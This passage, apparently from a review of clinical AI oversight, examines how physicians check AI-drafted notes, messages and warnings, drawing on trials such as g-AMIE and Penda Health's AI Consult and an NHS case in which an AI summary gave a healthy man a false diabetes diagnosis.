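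After the interview, the system writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical record with four parts: what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and plan.

The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, and then authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient has already left the chat, so the physician can do this whenever she has time.

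### Sixty simulated patients

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, each run three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases on the same screen, without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others graded the results.

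| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs that the interview covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Messages that the reviewer accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
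| Cases with a good overall rating after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Only one grader judged whether each interview contained advice, and what counts as advice is unclear. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80%.

The clinicians' lower scores deserve little weight because nobody had trained the clinicians to interview by text or to withhold advice, which physicians normally give during the interview. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of how well these professions perform in practice.

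Across all three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. But the graders found that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. Edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up advice but worsen the choice of tests.

This result may reflect less badly on the reviewers than it seems to. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so an edit was less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. Many edits only shortened its long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A line telling the patient when to go to hospital could prevent a death without changing the diagnosis score. Vedadi and colleagues also report that reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the cases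 and give no count. The study had no planted errors, so it has no figure for the share of errors that reviewers caught.

Even so, the graders thought the physician had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. The gate in this experiment put a physician in charge of the advice, but there is no good evidence that it improved the advice.

The experiment also can't show whether the screen's design helped. Vedadi and colleagues varied who took the history, but all the cases went through the same screen. To test the screen, they would have had to give some reviewers a plainer one.

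Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text, but the consultation times came from an earlier study rather than a randomised group in this one. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. In interviews, reviewers said the work took considerable effort and that they wanted other ways to reach the patient. Because the screen offered only two choices, some may have accepted a message when they would rather have asked the patient another question.

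### What happened with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 real patients before their urgent care visits at a Boston clinic. Unlike g-AMIE, this system told patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched each chat live by video, ready to stop it, and went over any errors with the patient right afterwards. The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with remarks three times, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as a future one.

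Live supervision of this kind requires a physician's attention throughout every conversation, which g-AMIE's delayed review avoids. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether supervision made patients safer.

In the same study, the clinic's staff received the transcript and a summary before each visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read either. They returned surveys for only 61% of visits, and those who didn't reply may have been busier. An unread summary did limited damage because the clinician was about to see the patient anyway, but with g-AMIE's gate the patient would have waited for an answer.

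A randomised trial of a different intake chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, checked whether physicians simply copied the AI's assessments. Software could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The trial paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption of AI content. That is fair for wholesale copying, but the result is weaker evidence about whether physicians copied errors, because the two sets of notes would still have looked alike if physicians had copied one wrong diagnosis in every hundred notes.

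A larger, nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US virtual-care company, is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

g-AMIE's reviewers had to decide for themselves which cases needed a closer look. Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice cost physicians 14 points, have since tested whether a warning can direct their attention.

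A preprint from June 2026 describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They each worked through six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for every case. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic-light rating of the specific recommendation.

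Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each generated a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averaged the scores to produce the rating. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange for anything in between.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. If the cues helped only in the three flawed cases, they raised scores in those cases by about 15 points.

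That is encouraging for such a simple addition, but the trial tested both cues together, so either one could be responsible. It also had no group that saw an uninformative light, such as one that was always orange. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a reminder to be careful, and reminders tend to become less effective over time.

The light can also be wrong. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 95% and 70%. The average is 86.7%, so the light is orange, even if the 70% rating came from a model that detected a real error. A red light on good advice also does harm if it leads a physician to drop a correct diagnosis.

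The light may have worked better in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's answers, and a model may easily detect a mistake it would not have made. In a clinic the errors would be ChatGPT's own. One of the three raters is the same model, so it might miss them, and the other two might miss some of the same errors.

More raters would not help if none of them had the care plan. The nurse could still see a green light beside "eating normally".

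Clinics in Kenya have meanwhile tried a traffic-light tool with real patients.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many products attach sources to each claim so reviewers can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries used such sources.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links to its sources. They marked whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

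With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall. CORA had also given the right answer in six of the 23 cases where a physician abandoned one, so bad advice can't explain those six.

The physicians' own judgement of the sources made a large difference to whether they followed CORA:

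| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is alarming because physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Those who saw no support for the wrong answer nearly always resisted it.

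These cells are so small that if four more physicians had held firm, 34.8% would have become 52%. The confidence intervals, 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%, don't overlap, so a difference probably exists, but its size is very uncertain.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random, so factors other than the citations may also have contributed to the difference. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate the sources separately. Misleading sources may also be more common on hard questions, where physicians are less sure of themselves and easier to sway. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same wrong answer and attaching a plausible but misleading source for a random half.

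Telling reviewers to ignore citations would be a mistake. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Following a well-supported answer is usually sensible, which makes the exceptions hard to catch. For example, a link to a genuine swallowing assessment under a proposed diet could reasonably reassure a nurse, but the assessment could be a year old.

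### How much the AI should explain

Reviewers can check an AI's explanation, but it can also persuade them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different format, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

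The group given step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group given the list.

Unfortunately, the format also changed how often GPT-4 was right. Its diagnosis was correct in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone, and 13 when it wrote a list, counting only the first item. So the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had better advice as well as a better explanation.

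Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, they found no significant benefit from it. The second analysis discards the cases where the AI's help mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either. A cleaner experiment would hold the diagnosis constant for each case and vary only the explanation.

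When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice in 63% to 80% of assessments, compared with 25% to 31% for a bare diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps ranking the alternatives makes it look as though someone has already weighed them. The percentages come from only seven wrong first choices with the list, five wrong bare diagnoses and four wrong conclusions from step-by-step reasoning, so a couple of unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

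### Who should answer first

Anchoring theory suggests that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, giving 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases.

One group of physicians saw a customised GPT-4's analysis before giving their own answers. The other group answered first using conventional resources, then entered their answers into the system and saw its analysis. In both groups, the system then listed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion.

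Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Both groups outscored the 75% that physicians achieved without AI. That baseline comes from the second group's own first answers, so some of that group's improvement could come from looking at the case again.

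This only appears to contradict the advice to let people think before they read the draft. The AI working alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, and staying close to a better adviser's answer will raise the average score. A review gate is meant to catch the AI's errors, but Everett and colleagues did not plant any, so they could not compare the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong. Even with this fairly accurate AI, the second group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physicians saw its analysis, while they rose in 52.

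The trial also found a problem with using AI as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI seems to have anchored on the physician's answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should run the AI's analysis before the AI is given the physician's answer, and hold back the result until she has finished, so that neither influences the other.

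This arrangement suits a diagnosis better than a routine message, because a physician who writes her own reply before opening the draft loses most of the time the draft was meant to save. The arrangement might still be worth using for the few decisions that could kill someone, such as relaxing a modified diet.

### Editing the text or telling the AI to edit it

A reviewer who finds a problem can correct the text herself or instruct the AI to rewrite it. *Editing with AI* compared these two methods with writing from scratch. Nine ophthalmologists used the three methods to answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery.

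Instructing the AI took less effort than editing the drafts directly, but it introduced errors, while direct editing was precise. The AI's drafts were generally accurate, and much of the doctors' editing adapted generic answers to Indian practice and to what their patients expected. Such changes need local knowledge, which is a good argument for having a local doctor review drafts even when they contain no factual mistakes.

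Nine doctors in one specialty are too few to show how often instructions go wrong. But an assistant told to shorten a diet entry could drop the line about thickened drinks, so reviewers need to see the differences highlighted, as they would for a bundled suggestion, and approve the entry again. This extra review offsets some of the effort saved by instructing the AI.

### Which features have a test behind them

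| Feature | Kind of evidence | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure with a traffic light | Randomised, one preprint | 7.6 points better; either cue could be responsible |
| AI's answer before the physician's own | Randomised | No clear difference overall; better final diagnoses and next steps |
| Step-by-step explanation | Randomised | Better than a bare diagnosis or a list, but the advice was also right more often |
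| Sources that seem to support the answer | Association | More right advice accepted, less wrong advice resisted |
| Editing by instruction | Comparison with nine doctors | Less effort, new errors |
| Transcript, note and message on one screen | No comparison with another screen | Unknown |

Only the traffic-light trial both planted errors and randomly assigned a feature meant to help reviewers catch them. Its outcome was a reasoning score, so even that trial does not report how many errors the cues helped physicians catch.

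None of these experiments tested a confirmation box or a typed reason for approving or rejecting a draft, the features that many software buyers would think of first. Doctors tick such a box for medicines in the chronic-disease system that Zhang and colleagues describe. Either feature might make reviewers stop and look, or might become another step they complete without checking the draft.

A trial could test the box and the typed reason together. Researchers would give every reviewer the same drafts with the same planted errors, and randomly assign each reviewer to have the box, a required typed reason, both or neither. They would count the errors each reviewer caught and the correct drafts each one spoiled, and record the time taken.

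The experiment could be fairly small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from one-third to one-half, each side of the comparison needs about 133 chances to catch an error. With four errors per reviewer, that is 34 reviewers a side, or 68 in total, and somewhat more because careful reviewers tend to catch several errors each. The traffic-light trial had 72. It would be harder to keep the experiment going for months, which is necessary because reviewers may notice a new box on the screen more in its first week than they do later.

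## Trials and usage records from working clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. The tool comments on what a clinician enters during a visit, and the clinician decides whether to change anything. In most of the gates described so far, an AI system writes and a person checks instead. Penda's arrangement is still informative because researchers have followed it through tens of thousands of real visits and counted how often clinicians acted on the warnings.

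Clinics where AI writes drafts have mostly produced usage records. These show how often clinicians start from a draft and how many of its words they change, but not how many errors they catch.

### How AI Consult comments on a visit

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see most of Penda's patients. When an officer moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an LLM. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

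*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains the three colours. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can acknowledge a warning without accepting it by closing the pop-up and leaving the prescription unchanged. If she changes something, the software checks the record again and may return a different colour.

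Penda took a while to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only on request, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits.

Penda also had to adjust the threshold for red warnings. In early tests, the model gave them for gaps in the patient's history that officers could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red for missing vital signs. Another early fault was that closing one red pop-up triggered a new check, which could open another pop-up. Once the tool was live, its responses slowed down as more officers used it at the same time. Officers can easily ignore a warning that arrives after they have moved on, and Penda had to rewrite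 the code to get the average response time below three seconds.

### Red warnings that officers left red

Penda's main measure was the share of visits that ended with at least one warning still red. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the software recorded the colours without showing them, so the two groups could be compared.

At first the tool made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, although one group was supposed to be seeing the warnings. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers, and told each one their rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

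Officers changing their minds after a warning explains part of that improvement. The share of visits in the AI group with a red warning on the first check also fell from 45% to 35% by the end of the study, so officers seem to have learned what would trigger one. Some warnings would have cleared even if officers hadn't seen them. In the group that never saw the colours, 45% to 50% of visits started red and 40% ended red, presumably because officers filled in missing details during the visit.

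A manager who looked only at the clinic's average would also miss the officers on whom the coaching had no lasting effect. Officers with the best rates got down to zero, but those with the worst rates got worse again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

A clinician can be right to leave a warning red. One officer complained that the tool objected to injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, to find out how often the warnings deserved attention. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

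Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions were unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases of full compliance, which is unlikely, the remaining 521 would come from the 805 cases where officers followed the advice only partly or not at all. Officers therefore ignored good warnings much more often than they received bad ones.

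This is consistent with the planted-error experiments, in which physicians let through about two-thirds of the wrong drafts. In both situations, the easiest thing to do is leave the existing text alone, so errors remain whether an AI system or the clinician wrote them.

One infant in the AI group died early in the rollout. The tool had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer saw them, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements or displaying alerts reliably. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had generated red alerts that nobody could see.

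### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, to check the records of 5,666 visits for errors. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The paper's abstract lists 39,849 visits in the study, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

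These figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 50%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. This is a useful improvement, but half of visits still had a treatment error that the raters considered clinically meaningful.

Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the final treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colour is informative, but a clinic that skipped its other checks whenever this one was green would miss many errors.

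The benefit also depended on more than the software. In the first month, before coaching began, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda was still fixing the tool during that month, so coaching does not explain all of the later gain. A hospital that only switches on a similar product should still expect a smaller reduction than the headline figure.

The size of the effect warrants some caution. The raters judged what officers had written, and officers with the tool wrote more, with a median of 600 characters per note against 490 by the end of the study. If an officer asked about allergies but did not record the answer, a rater would see a gap, and a tool that prompted her to record it would appear to improve her care. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and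 took part in the analysis.

The extra checking lengthened visits to a median of 16.4 minutes for officers with the tool, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

### A trial that counted patients who did not recover

The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes. Researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if the patient had come back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

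Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The AI group had slightly more failures but lower adjusted odds of failure, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group. If patients at a few such clinics were sicker or more likely to return, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

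Better decisions may not visibly change this outcome, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer prescribes. If 20 patients in every 1,000 have a treatment failure, errors cause half of those failures, and the tool prevents 13% of the failures caused by errors, then failures would fall from 20 to 18.7 per 1,000. A trial would need about 176,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more after allowing for patients who share an officer. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%.

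Some errors also cause harm only after 14 days. An officer who misses high blood pressure has made a serious mistake, but the patient will probably feel no worse two weeks later.

Patients may be happier after a bad prescribing decision. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects patients' expectations of medicine. They had not planned the analysis in advance, but it suggests that an officer who refuses an unnecessary antibiotic could raise her rate of apparent failures.

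A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Expert raters in the trial again preferred the AI group's notes, with about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But officers could copy the model's suggestions from the screen into the record, so the raters may partly have been grading the model's writing.

Officers' specific actions differed little between the two groups. Among feverish patients, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the comparison group received antibiotics. There was also no clear change in how officers treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. Many of these patient subgroups were small, so the results do not rule out better care, but they are a reason not to treat a well-written plan as proof that the patient received the care it describes.

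The independent reviewers did not link any death or hospital admission to the tool, but the trial was too small to exclude rare harm, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. Models newer than GPT-4o may give better warnings, but officers would still have to act on them.

The trial had a lapse in change control when a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Staff quickly noticed and corrected the error, which affected only 45 visits.

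### A report that doctors could not paste

The trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, offers some evidence on whether doctors copy what an AI system has written. It included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software could not tell assisted notes from unassisted ones in a test of 876 notes. The researchers also found no significant difference in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments that doctors recorded.

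But the doctors read each report on the patient's phone, an arrangement the researchers chose to prevent copying. A doctor who wanted to reuse the text would have had to retype it. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether doctors would paste AI text, even in large amounts, if they could. It is better evidence that the arrangement discourages copying. A hospital that wants doctors to read an AI summary without filing it can show the summary where they cannot copy it.

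Doctors could still have picked up a wrong idea from the report. They spent an average of 15 seconds reading it, and their consultations were 29% shorter than those without a report, so they presumably relied on some of it. The diagnosis in their notes broadly matched PreA's in two-thirds of cases, which could mean that PreA influenced them or that both were right. To find out which, the researchers would have needed to produce PreA reports for some patients without showing the reports to their doctors.

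### Reply drafts that clinicians mostly discard

Many hospitals now offer clinicians an AI-drafted reply when a patient sends a message. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians at NYU Langone Health started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. The study covered more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024.

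Other American hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three live studies in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of them, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those, less than a tenth of the wording matched the draft. Some clinicians may have opened the draft by accident and then deleted it. They made real use of the draft in 227 replies, about 25% of the total, which is much closer to the American figures than 58% is.

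Use also varied widely between specialties within the Dutch hospital. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although every specialty had the same prompts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not ask clinicians why. A generic prompt may suit routine questions better than questions about cancer treatment, or the departments may have had different habits.

Low use of AI drafts is partly a good sign for a review gate. When a clinician discards a draft and writes her own reply, none of the draft's errors get through unless she repeats one from memory.

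How much protection this gives depends on whether clinicians discard incorrect drafts, which none of these studies measured. At NYU Langone, clinicians tended to choose drafts that were shorter, easier to read and more informative. Physicians preferred a neutral tone, while support staff preferred a warmer one. A draft can be short, clear and kind and still be clinically wrong, for example by mistaking diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

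Discarding drafts also takes up the time they were meant to save. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who made real use of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to write, compared with 34 seconds for those who started with a blank page. They then wrote faster, so there was no meaningful difference in total time (153 seconds against 157). At NYU Langone, replies that began with a draft took 7% less time, but clinicians often lost that time reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts.

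The amount of an AI draft that remains in the final reply is a poor guide to whether the AI or the physician made the medical decision. In one study in the review by Hu and colleagues, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but rewrote much of the substance. Half the words in such a reply could come from the draft even if the physician had replaced all the advice.

A small edit can also change the advice. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe a patient with norovirus who had to send in a stool sample. The draft suggested waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The clinician advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. Changing only "three" to "four" would barely change a count of edited words.

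### How much of a visit note doctors change

Doctors use ambient scribes differently, because they need a note for every visit and the draft already contains most of it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California who volunteered to try a scribe for two months in 2024 and produced 7,545 notes with it.

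For technical reasons, the supplier could provide editing data on only 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words per note and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had written them. The 960 notes were not a random sample and included none from three of the specialties, so the figures may not hold for the other notes.

One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words in the drafts, and another changed 69.3%. They all used the same product, so the quality of the drafts can hardly explain a gap that wide. Specialty probably explains some of it, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% and family doctors 8%. Personal style must explain some of the rest, and some may reflect how carefully each physician read the drafts.

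The physicians also rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

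If the same rate applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a potentially serious error. Nobody measured how many of those errors remained in the signed notes. The true number of flawed drafts could be higher, because the physicians rated drafts of their own visits, mostly a few hours later, and could only report the errors they noticed.

In another Californian study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. They grouped the changes into 713 edits and classified each by content, with some edits able to fall into several categories.

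| What the edit changed | Share of 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Medical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Most of these edits changed clinical content. A clinician corrected the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug in tablet form, from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. Other edits changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, or "due to" to "likely due to". One replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative.

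This is good evidence that many clinicians read their drafts and change things that matter. It does not show how often they do so, because Guo and colleagues included only notes that clinicians had edited. They also did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were accurate. Some edits may have added details the clinician knew but never said aloud, which a scribe that only listens could not have recorded.

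Guo and colleagues recommend that hospitals teach clinicians to check the riskiest details in every draft, instead of just telling them to "review the draft". These details include medicine names and doses, test details, the patient's identity, and how certain the note sounds about a diagnosis. The advice is sensible, but a fixed list may draw attention away from omissions, which were the most common error at UC Davis.

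### What a low edit rate can mean

As with the chronic-disease reports, a low edit rate may mean good drafts or poor checking. The supplier's dashboard can show the same rate for a physician who reads every line and finds little to correct and for one who fixes the first paragraph and signs without reading the rest.

A high edit rate is just as ambiguous. Turning two paragraphs of a 500-word note into bullet points could change 20% of the words and still leave in a mistaken instruction such as "Start aspirin daily for ankle pain", while deleting that instruction would change only 1.2%.

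Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track how many notes doctors edit heavily and how many they leave unedited, to detect early signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant. A sudden change would be worth investigating, but it could have more than one cause. If the share of unedited notes rose from 15% to 30% after the supplier installed a better model, the drafts could need fewer edits or doctors could have stopped reading them. Taylor and colleagues are now studying whether the edit rate tracks doctors' ratings of draft quality, but even a close match would not show whether doctors correct the errors in the worst drafts.

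An audit of the unedited notes could help to separate these explanations:

1. The hospital keeps each AI draft, the signed note and, with the patient's consent, the recording of the visit.
2. It selects the drafts that doctors signed unchanged, together with a random sample of drafts that they edited.
3. An auditor who did not see the patient checks each draft against the recording and the health record, and lists the serious errors. She does not know whether the doctor edited it.
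4. The hospital compares how often the two groups of drafts contained a serious error.
5. For the edited drafts, a second person checks whether the signed note still contains each error on the list, and whether the doctor introduced any new ones.

Unedited drafts should contain almost no serious errors if doctors read carefully and leave only good drafts alone, but they should be about as bad as the others if doctors sign without reading.

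At UC Davis, the first part of this audit would cover 143 unedited notes and take only about 24 hours at ten minutes a note, plus the time for the comparison group. The notes would contain seven or eight serious errors if they were no better than the drafts that physicians rated. Finding none would be strong evidence that the physicians had been choosing well, since the chance of that result among average drafts is well below 1%.

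Estimating the catch rate for all notes would take far more work. Serious errors appear in 5.3% of drafts, so an auditor would have to read about 1,900 drafts to find 100 such errors, which would take more than 300 hours. If she read only 300 drafts, she would find about 16. If 8 of those 16 had been corrected, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

Signing times could be an easier way to detect incomplete review. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word note, so a doctor who signs ten seconds after opening it has not read all of it. She may remember the visit well enough to spot a wrong dose at a glance, but she is unlikely to notice that an allergy is missing.

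## Incidents in which an approval step failed

Usage records measure edits and time, but they rarely trace an error through to the patient. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) traces one to a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London. He had received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, although he had never had the condition.

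### A summary from "Health City"

The man assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. They looked through his notes and found AI-generated summaries. He later requested his full record and traced the diabetes diagnosis to an entry by Annie, a tool from Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming documents.

The entry appeared around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention that illness. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably caused by heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes, diagnosed late the previous year, and several medicines with their doses. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

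That address looks like placeholder text from a sample letter. Perhaps the software failed to read the real hospital letter and the model filled in the missing details, but this is a guess, because Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, whose job is to condense incoming documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before the practice files it.

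If Noble's account is right, the summariser noticed the error, which is the difficult part. Traffic lights, citations and better explanations are meant to help reviewers notice errors, so they would not have helped here. The error still counts as missed in a catch rate, because the false summary took effect. A usage record would have shown only that the draft was not edited.

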